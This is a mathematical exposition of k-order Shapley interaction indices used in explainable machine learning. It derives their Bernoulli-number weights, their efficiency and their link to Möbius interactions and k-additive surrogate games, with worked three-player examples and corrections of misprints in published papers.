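Three of the four Shapley axioms, in their versions for groups, also follow immediately, while efficiency needs a separate argument. The index is linear in the game because it is a sum of SIIs with fixed weights, and the SII is linear. The weights depend only on group sizes, so players with the same role receive the same value. The dummy axiom carries over from the SII because every correction to a dummy player, or to a group containing one, is a sum of zeros.

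### Why the amounts add up to the total

Bordt and von Luxburg prove efficiency by induction on $k$. At order 1 the amounts are the Shapley values, which sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. They then assume that the amounts at order $k-1$ have the same sum and examine what the step to order $k$ adds.

Fix one group $T$ of $k$ players. At this step $\mathrm{SII}(T)$ enters once for $T$ itself, with weight 1. It also enters the correction of every smaller non-empty subset of $T$. There are $\binom{k}{s}$ subsets of size $s$, and each has weight $B_{k-s}$. Altogether, $T$ changes the total by

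$$\mathrm{SII}(T)\left[\,1 + \sum_{s=1}^{k-1} \binom{k}{s} B_{k-s}\right].$$

Now put $r = k - s$. Since $\binom{k}{s} = \binom{k}{r}$ and $B_0 = 1$, the bracket equals

$$\sum_{r=0}^{k-1} \binom{k}{r} B_r.$$

This is zero for every $k \ge 2$, by the equation that defines the Bernoulli numbers. No group of $k$ players changes the total, so the total at order $k$ is the same as at order $k-1$.

In the running example, we start with 6 for the triple, subtract 3 for each of the three pairs and add 1 for each of the three players. The net change is $6 - 9 + 3 = 0$.

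The proof requires only that the same value of $\mathrm{SII}(T)$ appear in every correction. Suppose a programming error changed the SII of the pair 12 from 5 to 105. Players 1 and 2 would each lose another 50, the pair would gain 100, and the amounts would still sum to 12. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the interactions are correct. The same property is useful for estimation. Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) prove in *SHAP-IQ* that their estimates from random samples of coalitions preserve efficiency.

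A more general formula covers every coalition, not only the full set of players. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *KernelSHAP-IQ*, use the amounts at order $k$ to rebuild an approximate game. Taking $v(\emptyset) = 0$, they give each coalition $T$ the worth

$$\hat v_k(T) = \sum_{\substack{\emptyset \neq S \subseteq T \\ s \le k}} \Phi_k(S).$$

When the order rises from $k-1$ to $k$, a group of $k$ players with $\ell$ members in $T$ changes $\hat v(T)$ by its SII times

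$$\lambda(k, \ell) = \sum_{r=1}^{\ell} \binom{\ell}{r} B_{k-r}.$$

This again follows from counting. The coalition $T$ contains $\binom{\ell}{r}$ $r$-member subsets of the group, and each receives a correction with weight $B_{k-r}$. If $T$ contains the whole group, then $\ell = k$ and $\lambda(k,k)$ is the bracket from the induction proof, which is zero for $k \ge 2$. The full set $N$ contains every group, so its rebuilt worth never changes, which is the efficiency property.

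For pairs, $\lambda(2,1) = -\tfrac12$ and $\lambda(2,2) = 0$, so only pairs with one member inside the coalition and one outside contribute. The coalition of players 1 and 2 splits the pairs 13 and 23, so its rebuilt worth falls from $7 + 4 = 11$ to $11 - \tfrac{3+1}{2} = 9$.

| Coalition | Actual worth | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
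| 3 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 12 | 8 | 11 | 9 | 8 |
| 13 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 23 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 123 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

At order 1, the rebuilt game is the additive game with the same Shapley values, and its errors are as large as 5. At order 2, its value for every smaller coalition is off by exactly 1, and at order 3 it matches the original game exactly.

### Deriving the weights from efficiency

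The induction proof assumes the Bernoulli numbers and arrives at efficiency. It also works in the other direction. Suppose we know only that groups of size $k$ keep their SII and that each smaller group receives a correction whose weight depends on the gap alone. Call the unknown weights $c_1, c_2, c_3, \dots$, where $c_r$ applies to a gap of $r$. By the same count, a group $T$ of $k$ players changes the total by

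$$\mathrm{SII}(T)\left[\,1 + \sum_{r=1}^{k-1} \binom{k}{r} c_r\right].$$

The bracket has to be zero. To see why, take the unanimity game of $T$. Here $\mathrm{SII}(T) = 1$ and every other group of $k$ players has an SII of zero, so nothing else could cancel a non-zero bracket. Efficiency at orders 2, 3, 4 and 5 therefore requires

$$1 + 2c_1 = 0,$$
$$1 + 3c_1 + 3c_2 = 0,$$
$$1 + 4c_1 + 6c_2 + 4c_3 = 0,$$
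$$1 + 5c_1 + 10c_2 + 10c_3 + 5c_4 = 0.$$

Each equation contains one new unknown, so we can solve them in turn:

- The first gives $c_1 = -\tfrac12$.
- The second becomes $1 - \tfrac32 + 3c_2 = 0$, so $c_2 = \tfrac16$.
- The third becomes $1 - 2 + 1 + 4c_3 = 0$, so $c_3 = 0$.
- The fourth becomes $1 - \tfrac52 + \tfrac53 + 0 + 5c_4 = 0$, so $c_4 = -\tfrac1{30}$.

Continuing in this way produces all the Bernoulli numbers, and no other sequence works.

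*KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli et al.) states that the Bernoulli numbers are the only weighting that achieves efficiency, which is true only if the weights depend on the gap alone. Without this assumption, a pair's weight at order 3 need not equal a single player's weight at order 2. Let the weights at order 3 be $a$ for pairs and $b$ for players. Efficiency then requires only $1 + 3a + 3b = 0$, which has infinitely many solutions. With $a = -\tfrac13$ and $b = 0$, for example, the triple's 6 is subtracted in equal parts from the three pairs. The pairs then receive 3, 1 and −1, the players keep 3, 1 and −1, and the total is still $3 + 3 + 6 = 12$. At order $k$ there are $k-1$ weights and one equation, so the number of free weights grows with the order.

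Efficiency alone does not rule out these alternatives, but some give strange results. In the unanimity game of all three players, the SIIs are $\tfrac13$ for each player, $\tfrac12$ for each pair and 1 for the triple. Each player belongs to two pairs, so at order 2 it receives $\tfrac13 - \tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\right) = -\tfrac16$.

With the Bernoulli weights at order 3, every player and pair receives 0 and the triple receives 1. With $a = -\tfrac13$ and $b = 0$, each pair still receives $\tfrac16$ and each player $-\tfrac16$, although no player or pair earns or loses anything unless all three players are present.

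### Steps that change nothing

Every Bernoulli number with an odd index except $B_1$ is zero, so the correction vanishes and $\Phi_k(S) = \Phi_{k-1}(S)$ when the gap $k - s$ is odd and at least 3. In particular, $\Phi_4(i) = \Phi_3(i)$ for every player in every game with at least four players. The next table shows the weight of the new SIIs at each step.

| Step to order | Players | Pairs | Triples | Groups of 4 | Groups of 5 |
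|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1/2 | 1 | | | |
| 3 | 1/6 | −1/2 | 1 | | |
| 4 | 0 | 1/6 | −1/2 | 1 | |
| 5 | −1/30 | 0 | 1/6 | −1/2 | 1 |

For each group of four players, the recursion adds the group's SII once, subtracts half of it from each of the four triples and adds a sixth of it to each of the six pairs. These changes sum to zero, since $1 - 2 + 1 = 0$, so the single-player values need no adjustment at order 4 and their coefficient is zero.

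Single players' amounts can therefore change only at orders 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and those of pairs only at orders 3, 4, 6, 8 and so on. If four players earn 1 only when all four are present, each player receives $\tfrac14$ at order 1, $-\tfrac14$ at order 2, and zero at orders 3 and 4. At order 4, each pair's amount changes from $-\tfrac16$ to zero, each triple's changes from $\tfrac12$ to zero, and the group of four receives the whole 1. A higher order can thus change the amounts for larger groups even when those for single players stay the same.

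### Names and notation

The index has several names, and the letter $n$ means the order in some papers and the number of players in others.

| Work | Name of the index | Order | Number of players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bordt and von Luxburg | n-Shapley values | $n$ | $d$ |
| Fumagalli and colleagues, *SHAP-IQ* | n-SII | $s_0$ | $d$ |
| Fumagalli and colleagues, *KernelSHAP-IQ* | k-Shapley values, k-SII | $k$ | $n$ |

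All of these names refer to $\Phi_k$. For example, 2-SII means the index of order 2, including its amounts for single players, and is not the same as the SII of pairs. The pair 12 has an SII of 5 whatever the order, while its 3-SII is 2.

Two published versions of the formulas contain misprints. *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) gives the recursion correctly. Its explicit form, however, has $B_k$ where it should have $B_r$, and lets $R$ range over all of $N$ instead of the players outside $S$. As printed, this form would give the pair 12 a value of $\tfrac56$ at order 2, whereas the same appendix correctly gives a pair its full SII. In the appendix of *SHAP-IQ*, the recursion uses the number of players where it should use the order. With this misprint, the players in the running example would receive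 8, 5 and 2 at order 2, and the total would be 24. *KernelSHAP-IQ* gives both forms correctly.

The software library shapiq calls this index k-SII and has a function that converts SIIs into it. In its documentation's example, three players have SIIs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the pairs 12, 13 and 23 have SIIs of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. The rule for order 2 changes the players' values to −0.4, −0.25 and −0.25. These values and the pairs' SIIs sum to 0.6, as do the players' original SIIs.

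## Why the weights are Bernoulli numbers, and the cases k = 1 and k = n

A theorem about the SII alone shows that the Bernoulli numbers are the weights that turn SIIs back into Möbius interactions. The index of order $k$ applies these weights to the SIIs of groups of up to $k$ players and sets the SIIs of all larger groups to zero. This explains why the amounts at order 3 in the running example are exactly the Möbius interactions. Efficiency also leads to the Bernoulli numbers, one order at a time, but it does not explain this match.

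### The Bernoulli numbers

The sequence starts with $B_0 = 1$. Each later number follows from the equation

$$\sum_{j=0}^{r} \binom{r+1}{j} B_j = 0 \qquad (r \ge 1).$$

The last term of the sum is $(r+1)B_r$, so we can solve for it:

$$B_r = -\frac{1}{r+1} \sum_{j=0}^{r-1} \binom{r+1}{j} B_j.$$

When $r = 6$, for example, the sum on the right is $1 - \tfrac72 + \tfrac{21}{6} + 0 - \tfrac{35}{30} + 0 = -\tfrac16$, so $B_6 = \tfrac1{42}$.

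| $r$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $B_r$ | 1 | −1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | −1/30 | 0 | 1/42 | 0 | −1/30 | 0 | 5/66 |

The non-zero numbers alternate in sign from $B_2$ on. Their absolute values shrink at first and then grow without limit. In Bordt and von Luxburg's longer table, $B_{14}$ is $\tfrac76$ and $B_{18}$ is about 55. Weights this large matter only at very high orders, since the largest gap at order 3 is 2.

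An equivalent definition uses a power series:

$$\frac{x}{e^x - 1} = \sum_{r=0}^{\infty} B_r \frac{x^r}{r!}.$$

To check that the formula agrees with the recurrence, we multiply the series on the right by $e^x - 1 = x + \tfrac{x^2}{2!} + \tfrac{x^3}{3!} + \cdots$. The coefficient of $\tfrac{x^{r+1}}{(r+1)!}$ in the product is the sum in the recurrence. This sum is 1 for $r = 0$ and zero for every larger $r$, so the product is $x$.

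The series also shows why the odd Bernoulli numbers after $B_1$ vanish. Adding $\tfrac x2$ gives

$$\frac{x}{e^x - 1} + \frac x2 = \frac x2 \cdot \frac{e^x + 1}{e^x - 1},$$

and the right-hand side stays the same when we replace $x$ by $-x$. Its series therefore has only even powers. The term $\tfrac x2$ cancels $B_1 x$, and all other odd coefficients must be zero already.

Some textbooks and software packages set $B_1 = +\tfrac12$ and leave the other Bernoulli numbers unchanged. Both conventions are legitimate, but the formulas for $\Phi_k$ require $B_1 = -\tfrac12$. With the other sign, player 1 in the running example would receive $7 + \tfrac{5+3}{2} = 11$ at order 2 instead of 3. Players 2 and 3 would receive 7 and 3, and the total would be 30 instead of 12, so checking the total catches this mistake.

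### Undoing the SII from the largest group down

The SII of a group includes shares of the Möbius interactions of all larger groups that contain it:

$$\mathrm{SII}(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{m(T)}{t-s+1}.$$

We can remove these shares one size at a time, starting with the full set of players. No group is larger, so $m(N) = \mathrm{SII}(N)$. If $S$ lacks only one player, its SII is $m(S) + \tfrac12 m(N)$, and therefore

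$$m(S) = \mathrm{SII}(S) - \tfrac12\,\mathrm{SII}(N).$$

If $S$ lacks two players, $i$ and $j$, its SII is

$$\mathrm{SII}(S) = m(S) + \tfrac12\bigl[m(S \cup i) + m(S \cup j)\bigr] + \tfrac13\, m(N).$$

Now substitute the previous result for $m(S \cup i)$ and $m(S \cup j)$. Each contributes $\tfrac14\,\mathrm{SII}(N)$, so the full set appears with weight $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac16$:

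$$m(S) = \mathrm{SII}(S) - \tfrac12\bigl[\mathrm{SII}(S \cup i) + \mathrm{SII}(S \cup j)\bigr] + \tfrac16\,\mathrm{SII}(N).$$

This is the calculation that gave player 1 the amount 4 at order 3. The weights so far are $1, -\tfrac12, \tfrac16$, the first three Bernoulli numbers, although the calculation did not use efficiency.

### Multiplying generating functions

A general rule saves us from repeating this substitution for every size. Consider any transformation that turns a function $f$ on groups into a new function $g$ by

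$$g(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} a_{t-s}\, f(T),$$

where the weight depends only on how many players $T$ has beyond $S$. Grabisch and colleagues call these cardinality transformations. The SII is the case $a_r = \tfrac1{r+1}$ with $f = m$.

Suppose we apply a second transformation of this kind, with weights $b_r$, to the result. How much does $f(K)$ contribute to the final value for $S$, if $K$ has $r$ more players than $S$? It contributes once through every group $T$ between $S$ and $K$. There are $\binom rj$ such groups with $j$ more players than $S$, and each contributes $b_j a_{r-j}$. The combined weight is

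$$c_r = \sum_{j=0}^{r} \binom rj\, b_j\, a_{r-j}.$$

This is how the coefficients of power series multiply, once we divide them by factorials. The exponential generating function of a sequence $a_0, a_1, a_2, \dots$ is the series

$$A(x) = \sum_{r=0}^{\infty} a_r \frac{x^r}{r!}.$$

Dividing the formula for $c_r$ by $r!$ gives

$$\frac{c_r}{r!} = \sum_{j=0}^{r} \frac{b_j}{j!} \cdot \frac{a_{r-j}}{(r-j)!},$$

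so the generating function of the combined transformation is the product $B(x)A(x)$. A transformation that changes nothing has weights $1, 0, 0, \dots$ and generating function 1. Hence undoing a transformation means taking the reciprocal of its generating function.

For the SII, the generating function is

$$\sum_{r=0}^{\infty} \frac{1}{r+1} \cdot \frac{x^r}{r!} = \sum_{r=0}^{\infty} \frac{x^r}{(r+1)!} = \frac{e^x - 1}{x}.$$

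Its reciprocal is $\tfrac{x}{e^x - 1}$, the generating function of the Bernoulli numbers. This proves the inversion theorem:

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} B_{t-s}\,\mathrm{SII}(T).$$

Other indices have simpler inverses. If each player outside $S$ is present independently with probability $p$, the expected discrete derivative of $S$ contains $m(T)$ with weight $p^{t-s}$, the probability that all the additional members of $T$ are present. The generating function is $e^{px}$, whose reciprocal is $e^{-px}$, so the inverse has weights $(-p)^r$.

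| Quantity for $S$ | Weight of $m(T)$, with $r = t-s$ | Generating function | Weights of the inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative with all outsiders present ($p = 1$) | $1$ | $e^x$ | $(-1)^r$ |
| Banzhaf interaction index ($p = \tfrac12$) | $(\tfrac12)^r$ | $e^{x/2}$ | $(-\tfrac12)^r$ |
| SII (average over all $p$) | $\tfrac1{r+1}$ | $\tfrac{e^x-1}{x}$ | $B_r$ |

The SII averages over all $p$ from 0 to 1. The average of $e^{px}$ is $\tfrac{e^x-1}{x}$. Its reciprocal, $\tfrac{x}{e^x-1}$, is the exponential generating function of the Bernoulli numbers and differs from the average of the reciprocals $e^{-px}$. The Bernoulli numbers therefore come from the Shapley value's averaging, in which every coalition size is equally likely. If Bordt and von Luxburg had started from the Banzhaf interaction index, the weights would have been powers of $-\tfrac12$.

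The method does not cover the chaining interaction index, because that index weights $m(T)$ by $\tfrac st$, which does not depend on the gap $t-s$ alone. The weight is $\tfrac12$ for a player in a pair and $\tfrac23$ for a pair in a triple, although the gap is 1 in both cases.

### Earlier proofs

Denneberg and Grabisch (1999), in *Interaction transform of a set function over a finite set*, treated the SIIs of all groups together as a linear transform of the game and showed that it is invertible, like the Möbius transform. Grabisch and colleagues published the inverse with its Bernoulli coefficients as part of a more general formula, in which Bernoulli polynomials replace the numbers:

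$$B_r(p) = \sum_{j=0}^{r} \binom rj B_j\, p^{r-j}, \qquad B_1(p) = p - \tfrac12, \qquad B_2(p) = p^2 - p + \tfrac16.$$

Write $D_S(p)$ for the expected discrete derivative of $S$ when every outsider is present with probability $p$. They prove that

$$D_S(p) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} B_{t-s}(p)\,\mathrm{SII}(T).$$

For player 1 in the running example the formula gives

$$7 + (p - \tfrac12)(5 + 3) + (p^2 - p + \tfrac16) \cdot 6 = 4 + 2p + 6p^2.$$

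This is the expected marginal contribution of player 1, who adds 4 alone, 2 more if player 2 is present, and another 6 if both other players are present.

Their proof substitutes the Möbius form of the SII and collects the terms in $m(K)$ for each group $K$ containing $S$. If $K$ has $r$ more players than $S$, the coefficient of $m(K)$ is

$$\sum_{u=0}^{r} \binom ru \frac{B_u(p)}{r-u+1} = \int_0^1 \sum_{u=0}^{r} \binom ru B_u(p)\, y^{r-u}\, dy,$$

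because $\tfrac1{r-u+1}$ is the integral of $y^{r-u}$ from 0 to 1. The sum inside the integral equals $B_r(p+y)$. Exchanging the roles of $p$ and $y$ therefore leaves it unchanged, and we can also write it as $\sum_u \binom ru B_u(y)\, p^{r-u}$. Every Bernoulli polynomial except $B_0(y) = 1$ has an average of zero between 0 and 1, so only $p^r$ remains after integration. This is the correct weight of $m(K)$ in $D_S(p)$.

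At $p = 0$ the polynomials reduce to the Bernoulli numbers and the formula returns $m(S)$. At $p = 1$ only $B_1$ changes, becoming $+\tfrac12$. Using the convention $B_1 = +\tfrac12$ at order $n$ therefore gives the discrete derivative of each group when all other players are present, instead of the required $m(S)$. In the running example, players 1, 2 and 3 would receive 12, 8 and 4 at order 3, which is what each adds to the other two.

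Bordt and von Luxburg prove the case $k = n$ without using Möbius interactions as an intermediate step. They substitute the definition of the SII in terms of worths into the explicit formula for $\Phi_n(S)$, then add up the coefficients of $v(M)$ for each coalition $M$. The sum depends on the number of members of $M$ outside $S$ and on the number of players in neither set. An identity for Bernoulli numbers shows that it is zero if $M$ has any member outside $S$, and $(-1)^{s-|M|}$ otherwise. These are the coefficients in the definition of the Möbius interaction.

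For the pair 12, for example, the formula is $\mathrm{SII}(12) - \tfrac12\,\mathrm{SII}(123)$. The worth $v(3)$ has coefficient $\tfrac12$ in $\mathrm{SII}(12)$ and 1 in $\mathrm{SII}(123)$, so it cancels. The worth $v(1)$ has coefficients $-\tfrac12$ and 1, so its coefficient in the formula is $-\tfrac12 - \tfrac12 = -1$, as in $m(12) = v(12) - v(1) - v(2) + v(\emptyset)$. Bordt and von Luxburg add that their theorem can also be viewed as an application of a theorem Grabisch published in 1997.

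### Cutting off the SII above size k

The explicit form of the index, with $T$ in place of $S \cup R$, is

$$\Phi_k(S) = \sum_{\substack{T \supseteq S \\ t \le k}} B_{t-s}\,\mathrm{SII}(T).$$

This is the inversion formula without the terms for groups of more than $k$ players, which is equivalent to setting those groups' SIIs to zero. Since the inversion formula turns any list of SIIs into the Möbius interactions of some game, $\Phi_k$ must be the Möbius interactions of a game. The following theorem identifies that game.

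**Theorem.** For $1 \le k \le n$, exactly one $k$-additive game $\hat v_k$ has $\hat v_k(\emptyset) = v(\emptyset)$ and the same SII as $v$ for every non-empty group $S$ of at most $k$ players. Its Möbius interaction for each such $S$ is $\Phi_k(S)$.

For the proof, we define a game whose Möbius interaction is $\Phi_k(S)$ for each non-empty group $S$ of at most $k$ players, zero for each larger group, and $v(\emptyset)$ for the empty group. This game is $k$-additive. Its Möbius interactions come from applying the Bernoulli weights to the shortened list of SIIs. Applying the weights $\tfrac1{r+1}$ undoes that step and returns the shortened list, so the game has the required SIIs. Conversely, any $k$-additive game has an SII of zero for every group of more than $k$ players. If it also has the same SIIs as $v$ for the smaller non-empty groups, we know its SII for every non-empty group, and the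 inversion formula uniquely determines its Möbius interactions.

The theorem is limited to non-empty groups because the SII of the empty group generally differs from $v(\emptyset)$. The SII of the empty group is the average worth of a random coalition when all sizes are equally likely. In the running example, the average worths for sizes 0 to 3 are 0, 2, 4 and 12, so it is 4.5. For the additive game with worths 7, 4 and 1, it is 6. If we applied the inversion formula to the empty group too and cut it off at order 1, the baseline in the running example would change from 0 to $4.5 - \tfrac12 \cdot 12 = -1.5$. Fixing $\hat v_k(\emptyset) = v(\emptyset)$ prevents this.

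In the recursion, moving from order $k-1$ to order $k$ adds the SIIs of groups of $k$ players to the list. The correction to each smaller group is what these new entries contribute through the inversion formula.

Efficiency also follows without summing Bernoulli numbers. By the inverse Möbius formula, the amounts $\Phi_k(S)$ add up to $\hat v_k(N) - \hat v_k(\emptyset)$. The Shapley values of $\hat v_k$ have the same sum. They equal the Shapley values of $v$, which sum to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$.

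The theorem is stronger than efficiency. The alternative weights at order 3 that subtract a third of the triple's SII from each pair are also efficient, and the resulting amounts, treated as Möbius interactions, define a game with the right Shapley values, 7, 4 and 1. But the pair 12 receives 3, so its SII in that game is $3 + \tfrac62 = 6$ instead of 5. Matching the SIIs imposes one equation for each group size from 1 to $k-1$, as many equations as there are weights, and only the Bernoulli numbers satisfy them all.

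### The surrogate at order 2

Fumagalli and colleagues define the rebuilt game $\hat v_k$ in *KernelSHAP-IQ* by adding up the amounts $\Phi_k(S)$ within each coalition. We call it the surrogate of order $k$. At order 2 in the running example, its Möbius interactions are 3, 1 and −1 for the players and 5, 3 and 1 for the pairs 12, 13 and 23. Its worths, tabulated earlier, are 3, 1 and −1 for single players, 9, 5 and 1 for the same pairs, and 12 for all three players.

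In the surrogate, each player keeps its own Möbius interaction and receives half of those of its two pairs:

$$\phi_1 = 3 + \tfrac{5+3}{2} = 7, \qquad \phi_2 = 1 + \tfrac{5+1}{2} = 4, \qquad \phi_3 = -1 + \tfrac{3+1}{2} = 1.$$

These are the Shapley values of the original game. To compare the pairs, we compute how much each pair gains by being together, with and without the third player. For players 1 and 2 in the surrogate, the gain is $9 - 3 - 1 = 5$ without player 3 and $12 - 5 - 1 + (-1) = 5$ with player 3.

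| Pair | Original: third player absent, present | Surrogate: third player absent, present | SII in both games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2, 8 | 5, 5 | 5 |
| 13 | 0, 6 | 3, 3 | 3 |
| 23 | −2, 4 | 1, 1 | 1 |

The surrogate replaces an interaction that depends on the third player with its average. The same happens at every order. In a $k$-additive game, the discrete derivative of a group of $k$ players is the same at every coalition, because no larger group has an interaction that could change it. The surrogate of order $k$ sets this constant to the group's SII in the original game, so it does not show when an interaction changes sign. For example, players 2 and 3 hinder each other in the original game when player 1 is absent, but in the surrogate their interaction is always 1.

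Under the wrong sign convention, player 1 receives 11 at order 2. This is player 1's marginal contribution to the other two players in the surrogate, $12 - 1$.

The surrogate makes every single player's worth 1 too low and every pair's 1 too high, so its average absolute error over these six coalitions is 1. No 2-additive game with the correct worths for the empty coalition and the coalition of all three players has a smaller average. To make up for the missing triple interaction, the sum of such a game's errors for single players and the sum of its errors for pairs must differ by 6, so the average absolute error is at least 1. With more players, matching the SIIs and approximating the worths as closely as possible can lead to different games.

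### Games that share the same surrogate

A surrogate contains exactly the information in the SIIs of groups of up to $k$ players. Two games have the same surrogate if they agree on these SIIs and on the baseline, even if they differ otherwise. *Bases and transforms of set functions* (Grabisch, 2015) gives a way to list all games that share a given surrogate.

For each group $T$, he constructs a function on coalitions whose SII is 1 for $T$ and 0 for every other group, including the empty one. Its value for a coalition depends only on how many members of $T$ the coalition contains. If that number is $\ell$, the value is

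$$\beta^t_\ell = \sum_{j=0}^{\ell} \binom{\ell}{j} B_{t-j}.$$

Every game is the sum of these functions, each multiplied by the SII of its group. Unanimity games have the same role for Möbius interactions. Grabisch uses these functions to find all games with a given Shapley value, by fixing the multipliers of the single players and letting those of all other groups vary freely. The same argument works at any order $k$ if we fix the multipliers of all non-empty groups of up to $k$ players and adjust the constant part to keep the baseline.

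With three players and $k = 2$, only the triple's multiplier remains free. Its function has the value $\tfrac16$ for a single player, $-\tfrac16$ for a pair, and zero for the empty coalition and for all three players. Multiplying by the triple's SII of 6 gives 1, −1 and 0, exactly the differences between the original game and its surrogate. Multiplying by −6 instead gives another game with the same surrogate:

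$$v(1)=2,\quad v(2)=0,\quad v(3)=-2,$$
$$v(12)=10,\quad v(13)=6,\quad v(23)=2,\quad v(123)=12.$$

Its Shapley values are still 7, 4 and 1, and its pairs still have SIIs of 5, 3 and 1, but its triple interaction is −6 instead of 6. The index of order 2 assigns the same amounts in both games, so it cannot show whether the three players together reinforce or weaken their pairwise gains. With ten players, the index of order 2 leaves 968 numbers undetermined, compared with 1,013 at order 1.

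### Order 1 and order n

At order 1 the explicit form has only one term per player, $B_0\,\mathrm{SII}(i) = \phi_i$, so the index is the Shapley value. The surrogate is the additive game in which each player adds its Shapley value to every coalition it joins. In the running example, this is the game with single-player worths 7, 4 and 1, used earlier to show that different games can have the same Shapley values. It is the only additive game with these Shapley values and the same baseline, because a player's Shapley value in an additive game is the amount that player adds.

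At order $n$ no group has more than $k$ players, so the cut-off removes nothing. The formula for $\Phi_n$ is then the inversion formula itself, and

$$\Phi_n(S) = m(S), \qquad \hat v_n = v.$$

The amounts can equal the Möbius interactions even when $k < n$. If $v$ is $k$-additive, the SIIs of all groups of more than $k$ players are zero, so $\Phi_k(S) = m(S)$ for every non-empty group of up to $k$ players. Raising the order then gives each new group zero and leaves the other amounts unchanged. For example, a ten-player game with interactions only within pairs has the same amounts at order 2 as at order 10.

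Between these two cases, the order determines how much of the game the surrogate can represent. With ten players, a surrogate of order 2 has 55 Möbius interactions besides its baseline (10 for single players and 45 for pairs), while a general game has 1,023.

### Grabisch's k-additive measures

This small number of parameters made $k$-additive games attractive long before anyone used them to explain predictions. Grabisch and Labreuche trace the 2-additive case to Grabisch's 1997 paper on fuzzy measures. A fuzzy measure, also called a capacity, assigns an importance to every set of criteria in a decision. It is a game with $v(\emptyset) = 0$ whose value never decreases when a criterion is added to a set. Specifying a fuzzy measure on ten criteria takes 1,023 numbers, but only 55 if the measure is 2-additive.

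For a 2-additive measure, Grabisch and Labreuche give the SII of a pair as $m(ij)$ and that of a single criterion as $m(i)$ plus half the sum of the interactions of the pairs containing it. Solving the second equation for $m(i)$ gives $\Phi_2(i)$. The main effects that Lundberg and colleagues later computed for decision trees are therefore the Möbius interactions of a 2-additive game.

A surrogate need not be a fuzzy measure, however, even when the original game is one. Take the unanimity game of three players, whose worth never falls when a player joins. At order 2 each player receives $-\tfrac16$ and each pair $\tfrac12$, so the surrogate has these worths:

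| Number of players in the coalition | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original worth | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Surrogate worth | 0 | −1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

The first player to arrive lowers the surrogate's worth, although no player lowers the worth of the original game. Matching the SIIs preserves the average interactions but not monotonicity, so a single player can have a negative amount at order 2 without reducing the worth of any coalition in the original game.

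## How interactions among more than k players are shared out

In the running example, the group of all three players has a Möbius interaction of 6 but receives nothing at order 2. The amounts must still add up to 12, so the 6 must be shared among the smaller groups. Each pair receives half of it (3), and each player receives minus one sixth of it (−1). Player 1 therefore has $4 - 1 = 3$, and the pair of players 1 and 2 has $2 + 3 = 5$.

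The shares add up, since $3 \cdot 3 - 3 \cdot 1 = 6$. But the three players gain 6 by working together and each lose 1 because of it, which is odd. Other interactions among more than $k$ players are also split into positive and negative shares, which can be far larger than the interaction itself.

### The weight of each Möbius interaction

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) writes a class of interaction indices as weighted sums of Möbius interactions. In the SII of $S$, the weight of $m(T)$ is $\tfrac{1}{t-s+1}$. Since $\Phi_k$ is a weighted sum of SIIs, it has the same form, and we only need to find its weights.

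Fix a group $S$ of at most $k$ players and a group $T$ that contains it. The explicit form of the index adds up $B_j\,\mathrm{SII}(S \cup R)$ over all sets $R$ of $j$ players outside $S$, for $j$ from 0 to $k-s$. The interaction $m(T)$ is part of $\mathrm{SII}(S \cup R)$ only if $R$ lies inside $T$, and its weight there is $\tfrac{1}{t-s-j+1}$. There are $t-s$ players in $T$ outside $S$, so we can choose $R$ in $\binom{t-s}{j}$ ways. The total weight of $m(T)$ in $\Phi_k(S)$ is therefore

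$$w_k(s,t) = \sum_{j=0}^{\min(k-s,\,t-s)} \binom{t-s}{j} \frac{B_j}{t-s-j+1}.$$

Dividing $\binom{t-s}{j}$ by $t-s-j+1$ gives the same result as dividing $\binom{t-s+1}{j}$ by $t-s+1$, which simplifies the weight to

$$w_k(s,t) = \frac{1}{t-s+1} \sum_{j=0}^{\min(k-s,\,t-s)} \binom{t-s+1}{j} B_j.$$

If $T$ has at most $k$ players, the sum runs all the way to $j = t-s$. It is then the sum that defines the Bernoulli numbers, which is 1 for $T = S$ and zero for every larger $T$. An interaction among at most $k$ players therefore stays with its own group. If $T$ has more than $k$ players, the sum stops early, at $j = k-s$, and is generally not zero. Separating the two cases gives

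$$\Phi_k(S) = m(S) + \sum_{\substack{T \supset S \\ t > k}} w_k(s,t)\, m(T).$$

With two players and order 2, no group has more than two players, so no interaction has to be shared out among smaller groups. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) uses this for a model with two features, in which one feature contributes $x_1$ alone, the other contributes nothing alone, and the two together add $I$. The index of order 2 returns exactly $x_1$, $0$ and $I$.

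Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out that Recursive Shapley, an extension of the Shapley value, assigns an interaction to players 1 and 2 even when the only synergy in the game is among players 1, 2 and 3. They modify the rule to prevent this. The index of order $k$ assigns no interaction to the pair in this game when $k \geq 3$. It does when $k = 2$, because it then assigns values only to sets of at most two players, and the triple's synergy has to be shared among those sets.

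### Interactions among k + 1 players

The complete Bernoulli sum is zero for any $T$ larger than $S$. When the sum stops early, its value is therefore minus the terms left out:

$$w_k(s,t) = -\frac{1}{t-s+1} \sum_{j=k-s+1}^{t-s} \binom{t-s+1}{j} B_j \qquad (t > k).$$

If $T$ has exactly $k+1$ players, only the term with $j = t-s$ is missing. Its binomial coefficient is $t-s+1$, which cancels the denominator, and the weight is simply

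$$w_k(s,k+1) = -B_{t-s}.$$

| Players missing from $S$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of $m(T)$ that $S$ receives | 1/2 | −1/6 | 0 | 1/30 | 0 | −1/42 |

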